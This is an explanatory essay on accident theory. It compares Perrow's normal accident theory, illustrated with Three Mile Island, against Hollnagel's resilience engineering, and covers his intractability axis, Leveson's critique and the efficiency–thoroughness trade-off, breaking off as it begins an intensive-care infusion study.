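# From Complexity to Intractability: Resilience Engineering's Account of Accidents and Variable Performance

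## What did Perrow's chart claim, and what was resilience engineering's quarrel with it?

Normal accident theory and resilience engineering are two accounts of why accidents happen in systems that combine machines, people and organisations, such as power plants, airlines and hospitals. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that the structure of certain systems makes some accidents inevitable, however hard designers and operators work to prevent them. Resilience engineering emerged twenty years later among safety researchers including Erik Hollnagel. They looked for the source of accidents in the small adjustments people make in ordinary work to get a job done under conditions that no plan fully anticipated. Both camps distrust the usual explanation that a part broke or an operator made a mistake.

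### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to release the pressure. It should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, and the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

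The operators also couldn't see how much water covered the reactor core. No gauge measured it, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged the level from the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure, where the water was high and rising. It was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that could damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

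A presidential commission found that the operators' actions were the major cause of the Three Mile Island accident. Consultants to the NRC blamed the equipment design, the procedures and the training. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow wrote that neither better operators nor better equipment would have removed the problem. He later counted four failures, each of which the crew could have handled easily had it occurred alone. *Book Review*, a teaching summary of his book from Ohio University, lists them: the pumps stopped, two valves on the emergency water lines were closed after maintenance, the relief valve stuck, and its indicator light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. However, Perrow himself reported that the closed valves were apparently not an important cause.

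A more serious difficulty is that the accident is hard to call unforeseeable, and most of the evidence for this comes from Perrow's own article. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They avoided a similar accident because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity. An engineer at another utility had described the whole sequence in a report that reached the reactor's manufacturer eleven months before the accident.

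Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and an operator who remembered the right one would still have had to recognise which kind of accident was under way. As evidence, he cited the manufacturer's instruction to plants after the accident to keep the emergency water running. Several months later, following that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer's revised version was closer to the original one.

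### The two dimensions

In the 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" to mean nearly the same thing. By 1984 he had separated them, and his theory depends on the distinction.

The first dimension is interactive complexity. A system has it when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Its opposite is linearity, where parts affect one another in an expected sequence or at least in plain view. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the marks of complexity, and Three Mile Island supplies examples of several:

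- Unrelated parts sit close together, so that one leak or explosion can disable both.
- One component serves several others. The steam generators joined two cooling loops, and trouble in the outer loop became trouble in the reactor.
- Subsystems are interconnected, with many feedback loops and few easy substitutes.
- Controls interact. The water that protected the core also filled the pressurizer.
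- Information is indirect, as with the water level in the reactor.
- Understanding of the process is limited. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings.

Coupling, the second dimension, is how directly and quickly one part of a system affects another. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. People in a loosely coupled system can often improvise buffers and substitutes, but those in a tightly coupled one have only what the designers built in. At Three Mile Island, for example, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other manufacturers' designs would have given the operators fifteen or thirty.

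Both dimensions are matters of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and the Ohio summary suggests that a system prone to Perrow's kind of accident might be 90 percent linear where a safer one is 99 percent. Setting one dimension against the other gives the chart, with its four quadrants:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
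| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, everyone can understand what is happening, but nobody can isolate the failure, and other parts fail too. A university is full of unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but people can recover from problems there because another teacher can take the class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can retract a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Of the four, only the nuclear plant has both problems, because its failures interact in ways that baffle the operators and spread before anyone has worked out what they are.

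The chart's marks have no units, and informed readers can disagree about where systems belong. The Ohio summary, for example, reasonably treats the assembly line as tightly coupled, because a breakdown at one station needs a prompt response along the whole line. The lower, loosely coupled half of the chart also has far fewer accidents behind it than the upper half. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) observed that the systems in Perrow's book were all tightly coupled and differed only in complexity. That is slightly too strong, because Perrow also discussed mines, which he placed in the loose half.

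### What followed from the chart

Perrow called an accident "normal" when it followed from the structure of the system, though he expected such accidents to be rare. He also called them system accidents, meaning that several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected path. These accidents are much more common, and he considered them preventable.

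The theory therefore covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow reviewed the best-known disasters since his book, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl. He concluded that none was a system accident, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. So we can't test the chart just by counting catastrophes in the upper right quadrant, since Perrow himself attributes many of them to other causes.

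Perrow had another reason to think that good management could not make systems in the worst quadrant safe. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, but complex interactions require decentralised control, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. An organisation can hardly do both at once, and Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign.

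Perrow recommended that society abandon, sharply scale back or redesign complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Redesign would make them more linear and more loosely coupled. In 1984 he listed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* admired his analysis of organisations but called his treatment of the economic costs "vague and superficial". His later encyclopedia entry is milder in one respect. In it he accepts that engineers may in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, and notes that almost all systems that began in the worst quadrant have moved out of it. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. After the Fukushima disaster, however, Perrow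 (2011) still argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that normal accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

### Resilience engineering

In October 2004 a group of safety researchers met in the Swedish town of Söderköping for what became the first symposium on resilience engineering. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, describes a shared sense that work had changed and that the terms "risk" and "safety" needed rethinking. Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the founding volume, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), and Sidney Dekker contributed to it. They used "resilience" to mean a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep working.

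Resilience engineers objected that safety researchers studied accidents and neglected work that went well. An accident sets off an inquiry, often a mandatory one, but hardly anyone asks why an operation succeeded. Hollnagel (2017) called this regrettable in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*. He and his colleagues held that success and failure have the same source, which is that people constantly adapt what they do to the time, tools and information at hand. Usually the adaptation works and goes unnoticed. When it occasionally fails, an investigator who has studied only the failure will mistake the adaptation for the fault.

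Resilience engineers adopted two terms rooted in French ergonomics of the 1950s to describe the gap between plan and practice. Work-as-imagined is work as procedures and managers describe it, and work-as-done is work as people carry it out. Hollnagel gives the everyday example of a person who plans in the morning what to finish by evening and how, and whose day often turns out differently. This mismatch does little harm because the planner notices at once and changes either the plan or the work. The mismatch is harder to correct when someone else wrote the procedure months earlier, in another place, for conditions that may no longer hold.

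Three Mile Island had a gap of this kind. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve meant that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe routinely ran at close to 200 degrees. The crew had grown used to discounting the high temperature, and they did so again on the night of the accident.

Hollnagel wanted managers to find out what shapes the work and to keep its variation within acceptable limits. He did not conclude that they should force workers back to the procedure or rewrite it to match whatever workers do, because conditions keep shifting and neither fix would last. He granted that a few highly regular industries, such as chip production and pharmaceuticals, can come close to making work match the plan, at considerable cost.

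Perrow would have accepted a good deal of this. He complained in 1981 that operators are blamed for departures from procedure that end in an investigation but get no credit for those that succeed. He later objected that when investigators find conditions A and B at an accident, nobody checks the plants that had A and B and no accident. The disagreement is therefore real but smaller than the difference in tone suggests. In Perrow's account, accidents begin with failures, even if trivial ones, and the structure of the system determines how those failures can interact. Hollnagel thought that an accident could arise without any failure, from ordinary variations in performance that happen to combine. He also thought one of the chart's axes was wrong, so he kept coupling but replaced interactive complexity with how hard a system is to describe. Three Mile Island partly supports both views, because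 the relief valve failed, but the operators who cut back the water were doing what they had learned to do.

Both men were thinking of machines that follow rules written by designers, and of people who adapt. A learned controller instead selects actions by a rule acquired through training on data or experience. In a data centre, for example, it might set the cooling plant's pump speeds and water temperatures by a rule fitted to years of sensor records.

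If the cooling in that data centre failed, an investigator who followed Perrow would first examine how the plant's parts connect and how much time and slack they leave. One who followed Hollnagel would first examine how the controller and the staff perform on a day when nothing goes wrong. The two approaches differ on whether accidents come from a system's structure or from how it is performing.

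## Why did Hollnagel replace complexity with intractability?

Hollnagel changed Perrow's chart while comparing methods for investigating accidents. Swedish nuclear plants had investigated incidents with the same method since the 1990s, and their regulator wanted to know how it compared with other available methods. Hollnagel and Speziali therefore needed a way to match methods to systems. They expected a method good enough for an injury on an assembly line to be too weak for a serious event at a nuclear plant, and they used Perrow's two dimensions to express the difference. They kept coupling, which they found relatively straightforward, but replaced interactive complexity with tractability, meaning how easy a system is to describe.

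### Two senses of complexity

Hollnagel and Speziali explained their reason in one sentence and a footnote. "Complexity" can refer to a thing or to someone's description of it. They called these ontological and epistemological complexity, citing a 1951 article by the zoologist J. W. S. Pringle. Epistemological complexity is the number of parameters an observer needs to define a system fully in space and time. Ontological complexity would be the complexity a system has however anyone looks at it. They held that science can't discover ontological complexity, because nobody can state how complex a system is without first choosing a way to describe it.

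The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made the same argument in 1973, in a passage reprinted in Daily Improvisation's *ashby on object system and complexity* (2016). He measured a system's complexity by the amount of information needed to describe it. A neurophysiologist needs a very long description of a brain. A butcher only has to tell it apart from about thirty other meats, and since log₂ 30 is about 4.9, five yes-or-no answers are enough. Ashby accepted that this makes complexity depend on the observer, and he thought no other way of measuring it would work.

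According to Fioretti, who rejects the practice, organisation theorists have usually treated complexity as an objective feature of an organisation and measured it by counting the organisation's parts and the relationships among them. The count depends on what the theorist chooses to call a part, which supports the footnote's argument for measuring descriptions instead. But Hollnagel and Speziali could have accepted that argument, kept the word "complexity" and counted the parameters in a description. They chose ease of description "for practical reasons", which changed the concept as well as the label, because the ease of describing something also depends on how well people understand it and how fast it changes.

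### The tests

A system is tractable, in their definition, if people know how it works, if its description is short, and if it holds still while someone describes it. It is intractable to the extent that these fail. Hollnagel and Speziali gave two examples of each kind. They justified the intractable pair by saying that the activities are not standardised and change too fast for anyone to complete a detailed description. Taking the tests one at a time gives roughly this:

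| | Do people know how it works? | Is the description short? | Does it hold still? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home furnace** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Post office on a normal day** | Yes | Fairly | Yes, the routine repeats |
| **Nuclear plant outage** (a shutdown for refuelling and maintenance) | Mostly | No, many jobs run at once | No, one delay rearranges other jobs |
| **Hospital emergency department** | Partly | No | No, it changes within minutes |

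The last column matters most. Engineers know how the pumps and valves in an outage function, and they could in principle write down every job, but the list would be out of date before they finished it.

Hollnagel (2008) said much the same in the conference paper *From protection to resilience*. He listed four conditions, adding that someone must be able to make the description fairly quickly. He called stability the most important condition and in a way a synthesis of the other three. Poor understanding and a mass of detail both slow the description down, but this matters only if the system changes before the description is finished.

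The examples are also activities at particular times, which is easy to miss on a chart that shows whole industries. Hollnagel and Speziali specified the "normal functions" of a post office and chose a nuclear plant's outage rather than its ordinary operation. In an interview with PSNet, a patient-safety site, Hollnagel said other industries are far more regular than healthcare and mentioned the common description of a nuclear operator's work as 99% boredom and 1% panic. If that is roughly right, the same plant is fairly tractable for most of the year and intractable for a few weeks or hours.

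### The redrawn chart

Both charts appear in *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (Hollnagel, 2008), a set of lecture slides. In the new chart, coupling stays on the vertical axis, but the horizontal axis now runs from tractable to intractable. Hollnagel kept fifteen of the twenty entries in his version of Perrow's chart, including dams, nuclear plants, mining and universities. He dropped aircraft, airways, nuclear weapons accidents, junior colleges and trade schools, and added air traffic control, financial markets and public services.

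Hollnagel and Speziali noted that some of Perrow's examples also had to change position. They called the changes illustrative and did not explain each one, so the new positions are informed judgements, as Perrow's were.

The name of the new axis also changed, from "manageability" on the 2008 slides to "uncertainty" on the slides in *Resilience Engineering* (Hollnagel, 2010). The later chart adds healthcare, emergency departments, nanotechnology and large IT systems, among others. Ease of description, ease of management and certainty often go together, but they differ. A parent may manage a toddler well without being able to describe what the child will do next, while engineers can describe exactly how a breached dam will empty and still be unable to stop it.

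Hollnagel also used the new axes to claim that systems had shifted over time, pairing a panel for 1984 with one for 2004 in his 2008 slides. Hollnagel and Speziali traced the shift over a longer period. They wrote that industrial systems were loosely coupled and tractable before the middle of the twentieth century. Companies then integrated their operations, which tightened the coupling. New technology allowed faster operation and more automation, and processes came to regulate themselves under normal conditions, which made them harder to describe.

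This is nearly the opposite of Perrow's later view that almost all systems had left the worst quadrant. He thought air traffic control had done so by becoming more loosely coupled. Hollnagel and Perrow meant the same thing by coupling, so replacing complexity with intractability on the other axis can't fully explain their disagreement. Neither the slides nor the Swedish survey contains measurements that could resolve it.

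Hollnagel's shift may also come partly from where he drew the boundary of the system. In his 2010 slides, the "work system" of 1984 consists of people operating equipment in well-defined situations. The work system of 2008 also includes the organisation, the life cycle from design to maintenance, and suppliers and customers. Looking at the larger system makes sense because many accidents have causes in maintenance or management. But a larger system takes longer to describe, even if no workplace has changed.

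### Matching methods to systems

Hollnagel and Speziali started with 21 investigation methods. They removed eleven that overlapped with others or were not strictly for investigating accidents, and treated a twelfth, barrier analysis, as a relative of one they kept. The body of their survey profiles the remaining nine. In the summary they give the number as seven, but the groups they count there (four, three, none and two) add up to nine, so "seven" is evidently a slip.

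| System | Methods | What the investigator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled, tractable** | Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis; HERA (for air traffic control); root cause analysis; HINT (from the Japanese power industry) | Failed barriers, human errors or underlying causes |
| **Tightly coupled, tractable** | Swiss cheese model; MTO (the Swedish plants' method); CREAM | Combinations of failures, or of working conditions |
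| **Loosely coupled, intractable** | None | |
| **Tightly coupled, intractable** | STAMP; FRAM | Inadequate control (STAMP) or combinations of ordinary variation (FRAM) |

They placed each method according to its assumptions. In root cause analysis, for example, the investigator works backwards from the accident to a cause whose removal would have prevented it. This requires a tractable system, because nobody can trace causes through a system they can't describe. It also requires loose coupling, because in a tightly coupled system the investigator can't be confident that removing one cause will prevent a recurrence.

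The group is empty because people develop new methods after accidents that the old ones can't explain, and few notable accidents have happened in loosely coupled, intractable systems such as universities and research companies.

An investigator still has to decide where a particular accident belongs, and Hollnagel and Speziali suggested six questions for this. Three concern tractability:

- Had something similar happened before, at the plant or elsewhere in the industry?
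- Did procedures for responding exist?
- Did staff bring the situation under control quickly?

The other three concern coupling:

- Did the accident stay within one subsystem?
- Were the consequences familiar?
- Were they in proportion to the event that started it?

A "yes" to any question points towards a tractable or loosely coupled system.

The coupling questions are easy to answer for Three Mile Island, because the trouble spread from the feedwater pumps to the reactor core and the damage was out of all proportion to a few stopped pumps. The answers to the tractability questions are mixed. Davis-Besse was a precedent, and the plant had a procedure for recognising an open valve, but the crew did not get the situation under control quickly. The plant that inspired Perrow's theory therefore counts as tractable on two of the three questions. This is because those two questions concern what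 the industry knew and had written down, whereas the operators struggled to recognise what was happening.

The matching has other weaknesses. Hollnagel and Speziali judged the methods by their assumptions and did not try all nine on the same accident. They conceded that validity is contentious, partly because investigators rarely examine one accident in more than one way. Hollnagel had also devised two of the nine, CREAM and FRAM, although he and Speziali wrote that FRAM is no better than root cause analysis in general, only better suited to some problems.

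A subtler difficulty is that an accident under investigation is already over. The most important test of tractability is whether something changes while someone describes it, and past events no longer change. Hollnagel and Speziali recognized this when they placed CREAM among the methods for tractable systems, partly because it relies on the tractability of past events. They could best answer that an investigator also has to know how the work normally goes, and that normal work is still changing. That seems right, but it means that intractability is a greater obstacle to predicting accidents and writing procedures than to reconstructing a past accident.

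In its foreword to the survey, the Swedish inspectorate observed that most incidents the nuclear industry investigates belong with the more tractable and less tightly coupled systems. A fault in one subsystem may be tractable even if the plant as a whole is not. The inspectorate considered the plants' existing method suitable for incidents of some complexity and possibly too powerful for minor ones.

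### From intractable to underspecified

Tractability mattered to Hollnagel mainly because of its consequences for the people doing the work. In *From protection to resilience*, he argued that whoever writes a procedure has to know which conditions will arise, because a procedure tells people what to do under given conditions. If the system changes before the writer has finished describing it, some of the conditions will be missing or wrong. The work is then underspecified, meaning that nobody can describe its conditions completely enough to prescribe every action in advance. People have to fill the gaps by adjusting what they do. Hollnagel concluded that variation in their performance is necessary, and therefore "an asset rather than a threat".

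In an emergency department, for example, the work instructions assume that there is enough capacity to meet demand, according to *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022). In practice, the numbers of ambulance arrivals and free beds elsewhere in the hospital vary. Clinicians cope by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, deciding who can wait, and finding extra space. Verhagen and colleagues consider it largely impossible to specify such behaviour in detail for every situation. A longer manual wouldn't help much, because the right action depends on a combination of circumstances its author never saw.

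Hollnagel's inference from intractability to underspecification holds only if the system changes quickly or people don't fully understand it. A system that merely needs a long description fails one of the tests of tractability, but it need not be underspecified, because a patient author can eventually finish the description and write complete procedures.

His conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. If procedures have gaps, people must adjust, but it doesn't follow that any particular adjustment is good.

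Hollnagel limited underspecification to the human and organisational parts of a system. Machines, he wrote in a later book, need a complete specification to function, and people act as a buffer between the machines and a world that nobody has fully specified. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), the MIT engineer who developed STAMP, quoted this passage and objected that she had never seen an organisational system that was not specified. Large companies set out roles, responsibilities and authority in great detail.

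Both can be true because a job description differs from a list of actions. A hospital can state exactly who is in charge of an emergency department without being able to say in advance what that person should do at a particular time.

One of Leveson's own examples shows that the problem affects machines too. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm and heavy rain, and the crew tried to reverse the engines' thrust to slow down. The software had a safeguard against reversing thrust in the air. Its conditions for recognising a landing were not met, so it kept the thrust reversers locked, and the aircraft ran into a mound at the end of the runway. The software ran as its designers had written it, so its specification was complete in Hollnagel's sense, but the engineers had not allowed for every condition that can occur at an airport. The safeguard also prevented the crew from acting as a buffer.

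### How much is new?

Perrow's account of complexity already included how well people understand a system. Hollnagel and Speziali listed ten of his characteristics of a complex system. Four concern what people can know: indirect information, limited understanding of some processes, unfamiliar feedback loops, and specialised staff who don't see how the parts depend on one another. The other six concern the system's layout and workings.

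Perrow's axis is therefore a mixture, and Hollnagel kept mainly the part about knowledge. He added a test of whether a system changes faster than people can describe it. None of the ten marks covers this test, which he considered the most important.

The two axes do separate some cases. The pipes and valves at Three Mile Island changed little enough in the months before the accident that a patient engineer could have followed them on a set of drawings, including the connections that made the plant dangerous in Perrow's sense. An emergency department can be highly intractable because its patients and staff keep changing, even if it has none of the tightly spaced equipment or shared components on Perrow's list.

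Replacing complexity with intractability seems to have lost something. A designer can use Perrow's structural marks to decide what to alter, such as by moving two pipes apart or no longer relying on one pump for two purposes. A manager who learns that a system is intractable knows to expect gaps in the procedures, but not where the gaps are or which parts will affect one another. Intractability is better for thinking about work that changes from hour to hour, and complexity is better for thinking about hazards built into a plant's design, so an investigator could reasonably use both.

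### Tractable for whom?

Leveson has made the main published case against the concept of intractability. Her first objection was to the word, which Hollnagel used in a sense unrelated to its meaning in computer science. There, an intractable problem is one that no efficient algorithm can solve, typically because the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The objection is fair, since the term is confusing, but it doesn't count against the concept itself.

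She then went through the tests. She argued that people must know how an engineered system works, such as why an aircraft stays in the air, or they could not have built it. A learned controller is a harder case because no designer wrote out its rule. The amount of detail depends on the description, not the system, since anyone can describe the same system at length or briefly. The remaining test is change, which in her view limits intractability to natural or undesigned systems. She pointed out that Hollnagel's own examples, emergency management and financial markets, contain a great deal of design. Governments arrange supplies, communications and trained staff before a disaster, and exchanges have rules for halting trading in a panic.

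Leveson's first and last points don't fully support her conclusion. People can know why an aircraft flies without knowing everything it will do, and she wrote elsewhere in the same paper that complex systems now have too many possible states for anyone to test them all. She called the results "unknown unknowns". So engineered systems can also be impossible to describe completely. An emergency service can also have a fixed design while the emergency changes by the minute.

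The point about detail is more serious. Hollnagel and Speziali had already accepted it in their footnote, where they denied that complexity exists apart from a description. But their chart gives each system a single position, as if tractability were a property like weight. If the brain is simple to a butcher and complex to a neurophysiologist, they ought to have specified whose view of the nuclear plant they were charting. A grid operator may need to know little more than the plant's output and the dates of its next outage, while the manager of that outage needs to know about thousands of separate tasks.

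The best reply is that the purpose of a description determines how much detail it needs. According to *Representations and information as a function of scale*, a text on describing complex systems, a sufficient description distinguishes the system's states down to the level that matters for the properties someone cares about, and no further. Once that level is fixed, tractability is no longer a matter of taste. A system is tractable for a given team and purpose if the team can produce a sufficient description comfortably before anything that matters for that purpose changes.

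Suppose a hospital manager wants to decide how many nurses to employ in the emergency department next month. The manager needs the usual number of arrivals for each hour of the week. An analyst might get that from the records in two days, and the pattern might hold for several months, so the department is tractable. Now suppose the manager wants to prescribe which patient each nurse should see next. That requires knowing the state of every bed, test and ambulance, which changes within minutes. No analyst can keep up, so the department is intractable. The department is the same in both cases, but two observers could check whether an analyst can describe it in the detail needed before it changes.

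This reply saves the concept but weakens Hollnagel's larger claim. He wrote in 2008 that "all systems of interest are more or less intractable". If intractability is relative to a purpose, that claim is incomplete until he names the purpose, and for some purposes it is false. Leveson gave the example of an accident that can happen because a worker leaves a valve open after maintenance. Either the worker must always close the valve, or the designers must make an open valve harmless. She could conclude this without knowing how the rest of the maintenance is done. A system may therefore be quite tractable for someone who wants to rule out a particular hazard, even if it is intractable for someone who wants to prescribe all the work.

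The dispute has practical consequences. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks that depending on people to adapt is itself dangerous and means the designers have not done their job, while resilience engineers think such dependence is unavoidable. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) supports her case with the example of air transport, which constantly adapts and changes, depends heavily on people, and has seen its accident rate fall dramatically. She credits changes to the design of the whole system, many of them in its social and organisational parts.

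This is good evidence against the idea that designers can do little for a system that keeps changing. It is weaker evidence that designers can do without people's adjustments, because pilots and controllers were adjusting all the while flying became safer. Hollnagel's 2008 position on this was fairly moderate. He did not propose abandoning design, but wrote that safety by design must be complemented by safety in day-to-day management.

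The sensible policy probably varies within a single organisation. Verhagen and colleagues noted that some healthcare is repeatable and controllable, and that specialised clinics treating many similar patients do well with strict instructions and checklists. They warned that extra barriers can add complexity and make care less safe when patients have several interacting illnesses or the work involves large teams from different disciplines. A hospital that placed all its work at one point on Hollnagel's chart would choose the wrong approach for some of it.

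## Why do people trade thoroughness for efficiency, and why does it usually work?

People who work from incomplete instructions have to spend time working out what to do, which leaves less time for doing it. Hollnagel generalized this as the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO. Hollnagel had already put an account of it online when *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006) drew attention to it on a knowledge-management blog, and he published a book about it in 2009.

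### The principle and its rules

The principle is that people and organisations, in nearly everything they do, divide limited time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. Preparation includes recognising the situation, choosing a course of action and planning it. Nobody can maximise both preparing and doing, because they draw on the same time and effort, but every activity needs some of each. A pharmacist, for example, has to read a prescription to know which medicine to hand over, but has to stop checking at some point in order to hand it over.

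Hollnagel expected people to favour thoroughness where safety and quality matter most, and efficiency where output matters most. According to publisher Routledge's summary of his book *The ETTO Principle*, people usually give up thoroughness. He regarded the trade-off as a trait of people and organisations, and of machines only where a designer has built it in.

Saving a second or two at a time can add up. Hollnagel's slides on air traffic management, *The ETTO Principle* (2013), compare two ways of clearing a flight to approach Frankfurt. The standard wording took a controller about 4.7 seconds, while a shortened version took about 3, including a local greeting. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions and a busy hour has more than 50 arrivals, so saving one second per transmission frees over 11 minutes of radio time an hour. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, the controller would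 be speaking for 55 minutes of the hour, not counting the time pilots need to read instructions back.

Hollnagel also collected the reasons people give for cutting preparation short. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, lists 17 of these "ETTO rules" for work, including:

- "It normally works." Past success replaces a check.
- "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y." A resemblance replaces a proper identification.
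- "There is no time (or resources) to do it now." The check may or may not happen later.
- "If you don't say anything, I won't either." Two people agree to overlook something.
- "It has been checked earlier by someone else." The same list has a rule for checks that someone else will do later.

Organisations also trade thoroughness for efficiency. They remove duplicate checks to save money, set production targets, and ask staff to report only problems, treating a lack of reports as a sign that all is well. Hollnagel thought managers' trade-offs mattered at least as much as those of front-line staff, because managers are often far from the work and short of information about it.

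All these adjustments are approximate because people have limited time and information for fitting what they do to present conditions. Full compliance with guidelines and policies is often unrealistic. Hollnagel cited a count of about 75 that bear on emergency surgery for a broken hip, and a team that stopped to read them all would delay the operation for a long time.

### Good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon had described something similar in the 1950s. He called it satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of comparing every option to find the best. For example, someone selling a house might set a minimum price and accept the first offer above it. Satisficing is part of Simon's broader idea of bounded rationality, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies to accounts of effective behaviour that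 depart from the assumptions of perfect rationality.

Hollnagel attributed satisficing to the limits of the human mind, and what he called "sacrificing" to the intractability of the work. Even a nurse with a perfect memory would sometimes have to act before finding out everything relevant, because the patient's condition would change in the meantime.

The contrast is a little unfair to Simon, whose account of why people can't optimise included the environment as well as the mind. But it does affect the remedy. If the limit is in the worker's head, training or a memory aid may help. If the work changes faster than anyone can examine it, managers would do better to reduce the workload or slow the work down.

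### Why a shortcut looks safe

A made-up example shows why people keep taking shortcuts. Suppose a job takes six minutes, checking it takes another three, and one job in 500 has a fault that the check would always catch. A worker who checks every job completes about 6.7 an hour, while one who never checks completes 10 and lets a fault through about once every 50 hours.

In those 50 hours the worker completes 500 jobs instead of 333. The skipped checks would have taken 25 hours, so skipping them makes sense if the fault takes an hour to repair, but is reckless if the fault is likely to kill someone.

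The worker who skips every check can't quickly learn from experience how risky the shortcut is. He or she has an 85% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a fault, and a 45% chance of getting through a 40-hour week. An hour without a fault is very weak evidence that the shortcut is safe, though it seems to confirm it. About 98% of hours pass without a fault if one job in 500 is faulty, and 99.8% do if only one in 5,000 is. A fault-free hour therefore hardly helps the worker tell the two rates apart, although the first is ten times the second.

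Hollnagel gives the example of a circular-saw operator from a 1931 textbook on accident prevention. He had a stick for pushing boards past the blade, but used his fingers because the stick added several steps to each cut. He had done this about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, before he lost his thumb. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, reports his view that people doing recurrent work choose the quicker way as long as experience makes it seem safe.

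Leveson sees more danger in the same pattern. When people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they learn that skipping it is safe, even if it isn't. She cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people seeking efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour. They usually can't see where the boundary is until they have crossed it and something has gone wrong.

She is right that a long run of success proves little. In the illustration, skipping a check does no harm 99.8% of the time, even for a worker with no skill, because there is usually nothing to find. Hollnagel's claim that adjustments usually work can therefore be true without showing that people adjust well.

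A skilled worker would know which checks to skip. Suppose an experienced worker can pick out the 20% of jobs that contain 80% of the faults, and checks only those. This worker completes 9.1 jobs an hour, nearly as many as someone who never checks, and lets a fault through about once in 275 hours, less than a fifth as often.

### Relying on someone else's check

Shortcuts become harder to judge when several people take them. In Hounsgaard's example from Danish healthcare, patients had CT scans for suspected cancer. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full result but read only the heading, which saved time for other patients. He expected the heading to include any incidental finding that needed action, but the hospital's agreed procedure was to put only the main finding there.

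Physicians at a spine centre were then supposed to assess the scan before admitting the patient. They had a target of dealing with every referral the same day, and normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age, partly because the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan. Everyone could therefore miss an incidental finding, although each group had a sensible reason for what it did.

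Suppose that, in the invented example, a check now catches nine faults in ten. If one person checks every job, one job in 5,000 goes out with a fault. If a second person independently checks every job too, the figure falls to one in 50,000. But if each skips half the checks at random, trusting the other, it is about one in 1,650. Together they spend as much time checking as one careful person would, but they let through about three times as many faults, because a quarter of the jobs get two checks and another quarter get none.

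This can happen even when nobody is in a hurry. Leveson describes a hospital where patients having a new type of surgery needed a drug beforehand. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and nobody told her she now had to. Everyone thought someone else was giving it. This happened three times before the hospital investigated.

A common response to such cases is to tell people to be more careful. Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025) argues that this does not improve reliability when leaders say it to software engineers after a major incident, because it ignores the trade-off. Hollnagel thought that if everyone tried to be thorough, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve. He pointed to work-to-rule protests, in which staff slow an organisation down by following every procedure. He suggested insisting on thoroughness at handovers known to be critical,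 where work passes from one part of a system to another. This advice fits the CT scans well, since the trouble lay in what each group assumed about the others.

### Infusions in intensive care

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) examines everyday trade-offs in a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital. Nurses there use pumps to deliver drugs into patients' veins. A very sick patient may receive 10 to 20 infusions at once through a limited number of lines, and some drugs can't share a line.

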